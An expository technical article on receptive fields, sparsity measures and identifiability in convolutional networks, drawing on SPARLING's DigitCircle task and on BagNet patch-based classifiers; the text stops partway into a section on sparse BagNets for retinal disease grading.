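# Locality and sparsity in convolutional features: when input regions can be treated as independent

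## Footprints, independence and what it means to identify a feature

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data laid out on a grid, most often images. Its basic operation is the convolution, in which a small block of weights called a kernel (commonly 3×3) slides over the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the nine pixels under the kernel by the same nine weights, sums the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One kernel yields one number per position, and the grid of those numbers is a channel. A layer has many kernels, and its stacked channels form a feature map, an array of activations indexed by position and channel. The next layer takes that feature map as its input and processes it in the same way.

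A feature map is local when each of its positions depends on a fixed window of the input, and sparse when almost all of its activations are zero. A map with both properties looks like a list of separate findings, such as individual digits or protein binding sites. Locality and sparsity alone do not imply that these findings are independent of one another, or that they are the real parts of the input, which any well-trained network would have found. Explaining why requires a few careful definitions.

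### The footprint of an output

Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023), in *SPARLING*, a paper that the ICLR conference accepted for 2026, define locality as follows. Let x be the input, i a position, and p(i) the window that runs from i − r to i + r in every dimension. A map g is local with radius r if there is a single function gₗ such that, for every position i and channel c,

g(x)[i, c] = gₗ(x[p(i)])[c].

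In this equation, the output at i depends only on the inputs in the window p(i), and the function gₗ is the same at every position. This window is called the output's footprint, or receptive field, and is 2r + 1 inputs wide. The function can be arbitrarily complicated, even a deep network, as long as it receives only that window as input.

The footprint follows from the architecture by simple arithmetic. Suppose layer n has kernel width kₙ and stride sₙ, the stride being the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Let Rₙ be the width of the footprint after layer n, and Jₙ the distance in input pixels between neighbouring outputs. Starting from R₀ = 1 and J₀ = 1,

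Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + (kₙ − 1)·Jₙ₋₁ and Jₙ = Jₙ₋₁·sₙ.

A kernel of width k spans k − 1 gaps between its first and last inputs, and each gap covers J pixels of the original image, so the layer widens the footprint by (k − 1)J pixels. Eight 3×3 layers of stride 1 give a width of 1 + 8·2 = 17, so the footprint is 17×17 and r = 8. Gupta and colleagues use this depth in one of their networks, which has four residual units with two 3×3 layers each. A residual unit adds its input to its output, but the footprint stays at 17×17 because the added values depend only on pixels already inside the window.

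Strides make footprints grow much faster. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, listed the footprints of an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and the rule reproduces their figures. (A pooling layer keeps one summary value, such as the maximum, from each small window, and counts like any other layer.)

| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Footprint width | Spacing of outputs |
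|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 16 |
| Pooling 5 | 3 | 2 | 195 | 32 |

The input images were 227 pixels wide, so by the last row each output depends on most of the picture. A feature can therefore be convolutional without being local in any useful sense.

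Two outputs share no input exactly when their positions differ by more than 2r in at least one coordinate. This is because the windows around i and j overlap along one dimension exactly when |i − j| ≤ 2r, and two square windows overlap only if they overlap along every dimension. With r = 8, a horizontal offset of 17 is enough to make the footprints disjoint, but windows offset by 16 both horizontally and vertically still share one corner pixel, even though their centers are farther apart.

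The same inequality gives the motif cell. Gupta and colleagues call a small local pattern marked by one nonzero activation a motif. Its cell is the set of all positions whose footprints overlap the motif's footprint, which are the positions within 2r of the motif's position in every coordinate. The cell is 4r + 1 positions wide. For r = 8, it is 33×33, or 1,089 positions, and the motif's footprint is 289 pixels. No output outside the cell can depend on any pixel in that footprint.

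### Sharing no pixels is not the same as being unrelated

Disjoint footprints guarantee functional independence, meaning that changing the pixels in one window cannot change the output at the other. This is a property of the network, so it holds for every possible image. If a local feature is zero at some position, it stays zero however the image changes outside its footprint. A saliency map, which uses gradients to find the pixels that most affect a prediction, is valid only while the rest of the image stays the same.

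Statistical independence is a property of the images. Two regions are independent when knowing the content of one gives no information about the content of the other. Two distant patches of the same sky share no pixels, but they are not independent, because if one is grey the other probably is too.

A small calculation shows how much the two notions of independence can differ. Suppose the feature is the average brightness of a 17×17 window, and the image is noise, with every pixel drawn independently. Outputs one pixel apart have a correlation of 16/17, about 0.94, because they share nearly all their pixels. The correlation falls as the windows move apart and reaches zero when they become disjoint, so the two notions coincide for this kind of image. Now suppose the weather adds a common brightness to every pixel, which varies between photographs with the same variance as the pixel noise.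 Averaging 289 pixels removes almost all the noise but leaves the common brightness unchanged, so the correlation between two disjoint windows is 289/290, about 0.997, whether they are 17 pixels apart or 1,700.

In a local network, the outputs from two disjoint windows are therefore independent if the contents of the windows are independent, and usually correlated if the contents are correlated. Gupta and colleagues describe treating different parts of the input as independent, but they combine locality with a further assumption about the data, that the pixels of each motif are drawn separately once the layout of motifs is fixed.

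### What enlarges or breaks a footprint

Common components can invalidate the arithmetic above. An attention layer computes each output as a weighted average over all positions, so one such layer extends the footprint to the whole image. Global pooling does the same because it averages or takes the maximum over the entire map.

The effect of normalisation on the footprint is easier to overlook. A normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from each activation and divides by a standard deviation σ. If the layer computes μ and σ from the current image, as instance normalisation does, then every pixel has some influence on every output. Batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch of images during training, but afterwards it uses stored averages, which are constants and so do not change the footprint. Gupta and colleagues put batch normalisation directly before their sparse layer,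 so under the usual convention their feature map is strictly local only after training.

*Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (Buglakova, Archit and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in practice. Microscopy volumes are often too big for a graphics card, so biologists cut them into tiles, run the network on each tile and stitch the results together. If the network is local, two overlapping tiles must produce identical predictions wherever the footprint fits inside both. The team tested this on three datasets with a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for outlining objects. With stored statistics, the predictions matched exactly. With instance normalisation, the median disagreement on object boundaries was 0.11, 0.05 and 0.16, on a scale where 0 means identical outlines and 1 means no overlap. But on one dataset, the batch-normalised network's boundary score fell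 from 0.75 with current statistics to 0.49 with stored ones. A variant that also uses running averages during training scored 0.73, and its predictions still matched exactly.

Most networks pad the image with zeros so that the output keeps the size of the input. Padding doesn't enlarge the footprint, but near the border the footprint includes some of these zeros, so the output there depends on where the border is. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two pretrained classifiers and trained a small readout to predict each pixel's horizontal coordinate from their features. On natural images, the rank correlation with the true coordinate was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 for the same readout applied to raw pixels. On entirely black images, ResNet-152 reached 0.99. A black image has no content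 that could indicate position, so the border is the likely source. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, confirmed that the networks do not encode position without padding. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), position information survives global pooling because different channels carry it.

Padding has a limited effect when the footprint is small. With r = 8 on a 100×100 image, the footprint never reaches the padding at the inner 84×84 positions. At the other 29% of positions it does, and the claim that one function applies everywhere is only approximately true there.

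### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

Everything so far concerns the theoretical receptive field, meaning every input that could affect the output at all. Most of those inputs hardly matter. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the influence of each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In practice one places a gradient of 1 at a central output, zero everywhere else, and propagates it back to the image. The effective receptive field is the region where the result is not negligible. (Terms vary. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the area that can possibly influence a neuron, which is the theoretical field here.)

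The effective field is smaller than the theoretical one because central pixels have many more paths to the output than pixels near the edge. In a stack of eight 3×3 layers with all weights equal to one and no nonlinearity, a corner pixel of the 17×17 window has one path to the output, while the central pixel has 1,107², or over 1.2 million. Luo and colleagues showed that with many layers the influence takes on a Gaussian shape. For n layers with uniform kernels of width k, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). This is about 2.3 pixels for the eight-layer stack, compared with a theoretical half-width of 8. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field grows only with its square root, so the effective field is a smaller share of the theoretical one in deeper networks.

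That derivation assumes uniform or random weights, but training can widen the effective field. In a street-scene segmentation network with a theoretical field of 505×505, Luo and colleagues found an effective diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after. Recent measurements on other architectures fit the idea that the effective field is partly learned. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that receptive fields in a vision transformer, an attention-based network, widened from layer to layer in trained models but barely did in untrained ones. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) compared several image classifiers and found a highly localised field in the convolutional ResNet-50, a global one in the transformer DeiT-S, and a local one in Swin-T, which restricts its attention to windows.

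Arguments about independence should use the theoretical field. An effective field averages the response to tiny changes over inputs, so a region with a small average can still have a large effect on a particular image. In the tiling experiment, Buglakova and colleagues found the same effective field with and without instance normalisation, but only the network with instance normalisation gave mismatched predictions. Anyone looking only at the gradient map would have called both networks local.

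### The digit-circle task

DigitCircle, a synthetic task that Gupta and colleagues devised, illustrates the remaining definition. Each input is a noisy monochrome image of 100×100 pixels with three to six different digits in a rough circle. The label is the sequence of digits read counterclockwise from the smallest, for example 072634. The training data contain only these images and labels, without the digits' positions, their outlines or pictures of single digits.

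The true process has two stages. A local map g* finds the digits and records them in a 100×100×10 array, with one channel per digit and only three to six nonzero entries out of 100,000. A second map h* turns the array into the sequence. This second map has to be global, because putting the digits in order requires comparing distant parts of the image. In *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks*, Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021) make the general case for this kind of two-stage split. Their test task is to decide whether at least half of the patches in an image are identical. Local layers can only encode each patch and pass the code on, because any patch might still need to be compared with one far away.

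A learner trains its own maps, ĝ and ĥ, and can check only whether the final sequence is right. Does a correct sequence mean that ĝ has found the digits?

### Identifiability

A feature is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to harmless changes. In DigitCircle, harmless changes include using the learned map's third channel for sixes or placing its mark slightly off the digit's centre. Gupta and colleagues accept a mark anywhere in the motif cell of the true digit, which is fairly generous because the cell is 33 pixels wide and the image is 100 pixels wide.

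Features cannot be identified without assumptions. If φ is any reversible scrambling of the 100×100×10 array, a learner that applies φ after g* and undoes it before h* produces exactly the same sequences as the true process, so no number of labelled images can distinguish the two. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for recovering the independent factors that generated the data without using labels. In the simplest case, there are two independent standard Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂. The quantities (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians and explain the data equally well, though each mixes both original factors. The theorem proves that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more continuous factors that are statistically independent.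 Independence alone therefore does not identify the true factors, and one needs assumptions about both the model and the data. The paper also reports experiments with more than 12,000 trained models, in which random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. It leaves open whether the task is possible in practice, since real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit.

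Locality and sparsity are assumptions of this kind, and DigitCircle shows what each one excludes. Locality rules out a scrambling that flips the array from left to right, because an activation on the left would then depend on pixels on the right, outside its footprint. It does not rule out a change of code at each position. For example, if the ten digits are numbered from 1 to 10 and each number is written in binary over four channels, the map is still local and ĥ can still decode it. Sparsity can rule out this code, because it needs 1.7 activations per digit on average, while the true map needs one. A learner held to the true density (the average fraction of nonzero activations) could not use it.

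Some bad codes pass both tests. If the digits always sat on a regular grid, a learner could use one channel for both threes and sevens, marking threes at the grid point and sevens one pixel to its right. This map would be as local and sparse as the true one and would still give the correct final sequence, but the channel would not represent any one digit. Gupta and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that the other digits in an image do not determine a digit's exact position.

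## How the sparsity of activations is measured

To rule out a code for using too many activations, one has to say how many is too many. Gupta and colleagues use the density of a map g, which is the expected number of nonzero activations divided by the number of entries:

δ(g) = E[number of nonzero entries in g(x)] / (S·n),

where S is the number of positions and n the number of channels. Sparsity is 1 − δ. A DigitCircle image contains 4.5 digits on average and the true map has 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 entries, so the true density is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. About one entry in 22,000 is nonzero. The expectation runs over the whole dataset, so single images can differ: the fraction is 3 × 10⁻⁵ for an image with three digits and 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one with six.

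### Five measures on a small vector

Density treats a tiny activation and a huge one alike. Other measures take size into account, and they don't always agree. For n activations c₁, …, cₙ, none of them negative, the common ones are:

- The L0 count is the number of nonzero entries. Divided by n, it is the density.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the entries.
- Hoyer's measure is (√n − L1/L2)/(√n − 1), where L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, scaled it to be 1 when only one entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries are equal.
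- The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the entries sorted from smallest to largest, it is 1 − 2·Σₖ (cₖ/L1)·(n − k + ½)/n. It is also 0 for equal entries, and close to 1 when one entry holds everything.
- The Treves–Rolls measure comes from neuroscience and is the squared mean divided by the mean square, (Σcⱼ/n)²/(Σcⱼ²/n). Low values mean sparse. As *Creative destruction* notes, it runs from 1/n, when one unit is active, to 1, when all are equally active.

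Suppose a vector has ten activations, eight of them zero and the others 3 and 4. The number of nonzero activations is 2, L1 is 7 and L2 is √(9 + 16) = 5. Hoyer's measure is (3.162 − 1.4)/2.162 = 0.815. The Gini formula weights the 3 by 0.15 and the 4 by 0.05, which gives 1 − 2(3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.05)/7 = 0.814. Treves–Rolls is 0.7²/2.5 = 0.196. The table compares this vector with three variations on it.

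| Ten activations | L0 count | L1 norm | Hoyer | Gini | Treves–Rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight 0s, 3, 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.196 |
| eight 0s, 0.3, 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.196 |
| eight 0.1s, 3, 4 | 10 | 7.8 | 0.742 | 0.710 | 0.243 |
| seven 0s, 1, 1, 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.181 |

Dividing every activation by ten also divides the L1 norm by ten, but it makes no activation zero. The next layer can multiply its weights by ten and produce the same output as before, so training can reduce an L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. For this reason, *DeepHoyer* (2019) proposes a penalty based on Hoyer's measure, which does not change under this rescaling, though it applies the penalty to weights rather than activations.

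Replacing the zeros with 0.1 raises the count of nonzero entries from 2 to 10, so by that measure the vector is no longer sparse. The other measures change much less. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider the count completely inappropriate for noisy data. This matters less for a layer that ends in a ReLU or a threshold, which outputs exact zeros. One can also ignore entries below a small cutoff, but then rescaling the vector can change the count.

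The measures rank the vector containing 1, 1 and 5 and the vector containing 3 and 4 differently. The first is less sparse than the second by the count, tied with it by the Gini index and the L1 norm, and sparser by Hoyer and Treves–Rolls, because squaring gives extra weight to the 5. Hoyer and Treves–Rolls always rank vectors of the same length in the same order, since both depend only on the ratio L1/L2.

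Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria. Sparsity should stay the same when a vector is rescaled or duplicated. It should fall when activation moves from a large entry to a smaller one, or when a constant is added to every entry. It should rise when a zero is appended or when one entry becomes enormous. Only six of the fifteen measures are unchanged by rescaling, among them the count, Hoyer and Gini. Only Gini meets all six criteria. Hoyer fails only on duplication. It gives 0.815 for a vector containing 3, 4 and eight zeros, but 0.718 for two copies of that vector joined end to end, which makes it awkward for comparing feature maps of different sizes. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer because it is invariant to rescaling, but cautions that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

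Treves–Rolls, which was not among the fifteen measures compared, also meets all six criteria that Gini meets. Its value is a = 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the entries divided by their mean, and all six criteria follow from this formula. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) proves the criteria for a family of indices that includes 1 − √a.

Most of this disagreement disappears for a map of zeros and ones. If k of n entries are 1, Treves–Rolls equals the density, k/n, and Gini equals the sparsity, 1 − k/n. The true DigitCircle map is binary, so density gives the same information there as the other two measures. Density is also easier to read when a map is this sparse. Ten times too many marks lowers the Gini index only from 0.999955 to 0.99955, but makes the density ten times too high.

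### Sparsity per image and per channel

Neuroscientists distinguish population sparseness, where few units respond to a given stimulus, from lifetime sparseness, where a given unit responds to few stimuli. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with the same formula, (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), applied to all units on one image for population sparseness and to one unit over all images for lifetime sparseness.

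A code can be sparse across units for each image without being sparse across images for each unit, and vice versa. Suppose a network has four units and sees four images. If the same unit responds to every image and the others never respond, each image activates a quarter of the units, but the one working unit is always on. If instead all four units respond to the first image and none respond to the rest, each unit is on for a quarter of the images, but the first image activates every unit. The average density is 4/16 in both cases. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* describes the two kinds of sparseness as surprisingly poorly correlated for some codes.

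In a convolutional map, the sparsity of a channel is averaged over positions as well as images, because the channel applies the same function everywhere. If all digits are equally common in DigitCircle, each appears in 45% of images, so each channel of the true map has a density of 0.45/10,000 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The pooled density, meaning the density over all channels together, is the same. But a learner could reach that pooled density by putting every mark in one channel, with density 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, and leaving the other nine empty.

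Gupta and colleagues compared the two ways of setting a limit. With a single threshold for all channels, which fixes only the pooled density, some channels came to represent several digits. The network confused digits more often and made more errors in the final sequence, although it produced fewer marks away from any digit. With a separate threshold for each channel, every channel had the same density and both kinds of confusion fell. Separate thresholds suit DigitCircle because its digits are about equally common. A channel for a much rarer motif would still be held to the same density, so it would also produce false marks or mark some of another motif's occurrences.

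### Sparse activations, sparse weights and sparse Jacobians

The word "sparse" can also describe a network's weights, meaning that most of them are zero. Weights are fixed after training, so a missing connection is missing for every input, but the set of nonzero activations changes from one image to the next. Gupta and colleagues point out that pruning, which removes weights, therefore cannot by itself produce sparse activations. A network with few nonzero weights can still produce nonzero outputs everywhere, and a high final threshold can make almost all outputs zero even if no weight is zero.

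The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. It is sparse when each output responds to small changes in only a few inputs, which locality guarantees. With 17×17 footprints on a 100×100 image, an output can depend on at most 289 of the 10,000 pixels, so at least 97% of the Jacobian is zero even if every activation is nonzero. A global map can have very few nonzero activations even though each one depends on the whole image.

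Zero activations and zero derivatives partly overlap, since an activation that a ReLU has set to zero usually has zero derivatives too. But a larger change inside the footprint could make that activation nonzero, so only the zeros that come from locality support a claim of functional independence.

In Hoyer's experiments, the features learned depended on whether the weights or the activations were sparse. His method approximates each image as a weighted sum of basis images, with all values nonnegative. The coefficients in the sum correspond to activations, and the basis images correspond to weights. On face photographs, fixing the sparseness of the basis images at 0.8 gave local parts of faces. Fixing only the sparseness of the coefficients at 0.8 gave global features, because each coefficient then had to account for more of the image. But on patches of natural scenes, a coefficient sparseness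 of 0.85 gave small oriented edges and lines. Whether sparse activations lead to local features therefore depends on the data, so it is safer to build locality into the architecture when a method needs it.

### How density limits information

Density also limits how much information a feature map can carry about its input. Let X be the input and M = g(X) the map. The entropy H(M) is the average number of bits needed to describe M, and the mutual information I(X;M) is the number of bits of information M carries about X. Gupta and colleagues derive their bound in four steps.

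1. A map cannot give more information than it contains, so I(X;M) ≤ H(M).
2. Describing all entries separately takes at least as many bits as describing them together, so H(M) is at most the sum of the entropies of the single entries.
3. To describe one entry, first state whether it is zero. If it is nonzero with probability p, this costs H(B(p)) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the entry is nonzero, stating its value costs at most η further bits. The total is at most H(B(p)) + ηp.
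4. Entries can have different probabilities, but their average is δ. Because H(B(p)) is a concave function of p, its average over the entries is at most H(B(δ)).

Adding up the S·n entries gives

I(X;M) ≤ Sn(H(B(δ)) + ηδ).

η has to be determined by experiment, because a real-valued activation could in principle carry many bits. Gupta and colleagues rounded the nonzero activations of trained networks to a limited number of levels and measured how much the final error rose. They settled on 16 levels, or η = 4 bits, counting a rise of less than 0.1% as negligible. The bound with η = 4 is therefore only as good as this estimate of how much detail the rest of the network uses.

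For DigitCircle, Sn is 100,000 and H(B(4.5 × 10⁻⁵)) is about 7.15 × 10⁻⁴ bits. The bound is therefore 71.5 bits to specify which entries are nonzero plus 18 bits for their sizes, or about 90 bits per image. At a density of 5%, which many people would call sparse, H(B(δ)) is 0.286 bits and the bound is 28,640 + 20,000, or about 49,000 bits, more than 500 times as much.

The first network can produce a map with 5% density without recognising any digits. It could mark each dark pixel in the map's first channel and leave the other nine channels empty. If at most half the pixels are dark, at most 5,000 of the 100,000 entries are nonzero, so the map meets a pooled limit of 5%. The map is also perfectly local, with a footprint of one pixel, but it is only a black-and-white copy of the image, and the second network would have to do all the recognition. Such a copy is impossible at the true density,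 because copying an arbitrary black-and-white pattern from one 17×17 footprint takes 289 bits, over three times the number available for the entire image. The first network therefore has to summarise each digit before passing it on.

### What a low density leaves open

The bound limits how much information the map contains but doesn't determine what that information describes. Any filter can reach any density if its threshold is high enough. One could fill a 17×17 filter with random numbers, apply it to every window and keep only the strongest responses, an average of 4.5 per image. The resulting map would be as sparse and local as the true one, but there would be no reason to expect its marks to fall on digits.

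Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, found that sparsity can fall while a network learns useful features. They simulated 250 model neurons learning from natural images. The neurons began with random receptive fields, high firing thresholds and strong inhibition between them, and ended with the localised, oriented fields typical of the visual cortex. Sparsity fell during learning, whether they measured it as the fraction of inactive units, across units for each image, or across images for each unit. When they started the same model with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, sparsity rose instead, and the final receptive fields were similar. Whether sparsity rose or fell depended on the starting conditions, so a rise during training is poor evidence that a network has learned better features.

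Requiring the final output to be correct rules out most meaningless maps. Gupta and colleagues trained one network with an L1 penalty, and it reached a density of 0.021%, or about 21 activations per image, but 91% of those activations fell outside every digit's cell. Its end-to-end error was 70%, so it would have failed a check on the final sequence.

Some wrong codes would also pass that check, because even 90 bits leave spare capacity. Identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, and the size of a single activation can carry 4. A learner under a pooled limit could therefore put all digits in one channel and distinguish them by activation size. Separate limits for each channel rule out that code, but two channels could still each hold half the threes and half the sevens, distinguished by size. The identifiability theorem of Gupta and colleagues avoids this problem by treating activations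 as binary, which sets η to zero. An activation's position can carry even more information, up to 10 bits, because a motif cell has 1,089 positions. The off-grid code for threes and sevens uses only one of those bits, and lowering the density to its true value does not prevent it.

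## BagNet: classifying an image from small patches

A local network can be useful without any limit on its density. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built image classifiers in which each feature depends on a patch of at most 33×33 pixels, about 2% of a 224×224 image. They called these networks BagNets, after the bag-of-features models that led image classification before deep learning. A bag-of-features model counts how often certain small visual patterns occur in an image and ignores where they are, just as a bag-of-words model counts the words in a document and ignores their order.

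### From patches to a class

A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which combine the channels at a single position and so add nothing to the footprint. They also changed some of the strides. Five 3×3 layers, working at spacings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, are enough to give a footprint with a width of 1 + 2(1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 33 pixels. Without the last of these layers the width is 17, and without the last two it is 9. They tested all three widths and named the networks BagNet-33, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9.

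The network classifies an image in four steps.

1. It converts each patch into 2,048 numbers, the patch's features.
2. A linear classifier, the same for every patch, converts the features into one score per class. The scores for one class over all patches form that class's evidence map.
3. The network averages each evidence map over all positions, which gives one score for the class, also called its logit.
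4. A softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum.

### Why the contributions add up

Let f(p) be the features of patch p, N the number of patches, and w and b the weights and bias of the classifier for some class. Averaging the features first and classifying afterwards gives the class score

ℓ = w · (1/N)Σₚ f(p) + b = (1/N)Σₚ (w · f(p) + b) = (1/N)Σₚ E(p),

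where E(p) is the evidence from patch p. Averaging and classifying are both linear, so their order makes no difference. The contribution of patch p to the class score is exactly E(p)/N, with no approximation.

An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear classifier, so the same equation holds for it. But its f(p) depends on the whole image, so the equation only divides the score among positions in the last feature map. In a BagNet, the equation divides the score among patches of the image, because each f(p) depends on a single small patch and is unaffected by anything outside it.

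If several altered regions of an image lie more than q pixels apart, where q is the patch width, no patch can overlap two of them. The total change in a class score is therefore the sum of the changes that each alteration would cause alone. Brendel and Bethge point out the odd consequence that a picture of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the model does not require a frame and a saddle as well.

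A patch's contribution to the class scores does not depend on the rest of the image, but its effect on the class probabilities does, because the softmax is nonlinear. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the two class scores. If a patch raises d by 2, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 when d starts at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 when d starts at 4. In both cases, the patch multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4.

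### Accuracy

ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. BagNet-33 reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, and BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The best older bag-of-features models had reached about 75%. The BagNet results were surprising in 2019 because a 17×17 patch covers only 0.6% of the image and the model ignores how the patches are arranged.

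BagNets are much less accurate than current classifiers. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists top-1 accuracies of 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% for BagNet-9, -17 and -33, compared with 84.1% for the vision transformer DINOv2-B/14. The small patches probably don't explain the whole gap, because DINOv2-B/14 was also trained differently. BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink the feature map less between layers.

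### Do standard networks also treat distant regions separately?

Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks work much like BagNets. They compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 in several ways, and the results differed a good deal between networks.

In the simplest comparison, the class scores of BagNet-9, -17 and -33 had correlations of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 with those of VGG-16. BagNet-33 also tended to have high or low accuracy on the same classes as the standard networks. But similar outputs can come from quite different computations, so the other tests altered the images.

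One test used a texture-synthesis algorithm to scramble images, producing new ones with nearly the same local feature statistics as the originals but a different spatial arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the objects had lost their overall shape. This is good evidence that VGG-16 can classify images without their global arrangement. The evidence does not extend to the other networks, because the algorithm is known to fail on ResNets and DenseNets.

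The most direct test measured interactions between regions. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which masked about a quarter of the image. They then compared the change in the class score when all these patches were masked together with the sum of the changes when each was masked alone. The two are equal for a BagNet with a matching patch size. For the standard networks, they plotted the correlation between the two values at different patch sizes. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and the deeper, more accurate networks showed more. A high correlation does not prove additivity, because the correlation would still be perfect if masking the patches together always had twice the effect of the separate maskings combined.

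The last experiment tested whether BagNets and standard networks rely on the same parts of an image. The team masked the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels ranked highest in a heatmap, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability the tested network still gave the leading class. A lower probability means the heatmap better identified the regions the network needed. The first four heatmaps in the table come from standard attribution methods with full access to the tested network, while the BagNet heatmaps come from a different network.

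| Source of the heatmap | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| ε-LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

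BagNet-17 gave the best heatmap for all four networks, even though it had no access to them. So the same small regions matter to both kinds of model. But this doesn't show how a standard network combines those regions. It could respond to an eye only when there is an ear nearby, and masking the eye would still lower its score.

Later experiments show that whether patches can be treated as independent depends heavily on the network. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared a network's features for a whole image with the sum of its features for the separate patches. The two were closer for ResNets than for vision transformers, whose attention layers mix distant patches from the start.

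In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut 800 images into square tiles and shuffled the tiles. With a 3×3 grid, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy. With a 6×6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28%. On this finer grid, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and human participants kept 76%. The drop to 28% suggests that the network with basic training did not treat 37-pixel tiles as independent. But it can't show that the network needed long-range arrangement, because the cuts also damage local content. Only about 2% of 33×33 windows fit inside a single 37-pixel tile, so the cuts would break up most of the patches that even BagNet-33 uses.

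Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which the arrangement is the only useful information. They generated pairs of images that use the same 16 square pieces, arranged one way to show, for example, a wolf and another way to show an elephant. A model scores only if it classifies both images correctly, and with nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the new patterns where the pieces meet were not enough to identify the objects. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, a vision transformer with supervised training 23.6%, and DINOv2-B/14 61.1%. SigLIP, a transformer trained on images with text, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than that of the supervised transformer.

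The team also restricted attention inside DINOv2. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could attend only to neighbours within one or two patches, but barely changed when it could attend only to patches further away. The 2019 description therefore fits VGG-16 fairly well, deeper convolutional networks less well, and some newer transformers hardly at all.

### Sparse BagNets for retinal disease

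Exact contributions are useful only if people can make sense of them. Diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, is a good test case because its early signs are small, scattered lesions in the retina. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, found that an ordinary BagNet spread its evidence across healthy tissue too, with many positive and negative values. They therefore added an L1 penalty to the training loss:

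loss = classification error + λ · Σ|E(p)|,

where the sum runs over all patches and classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

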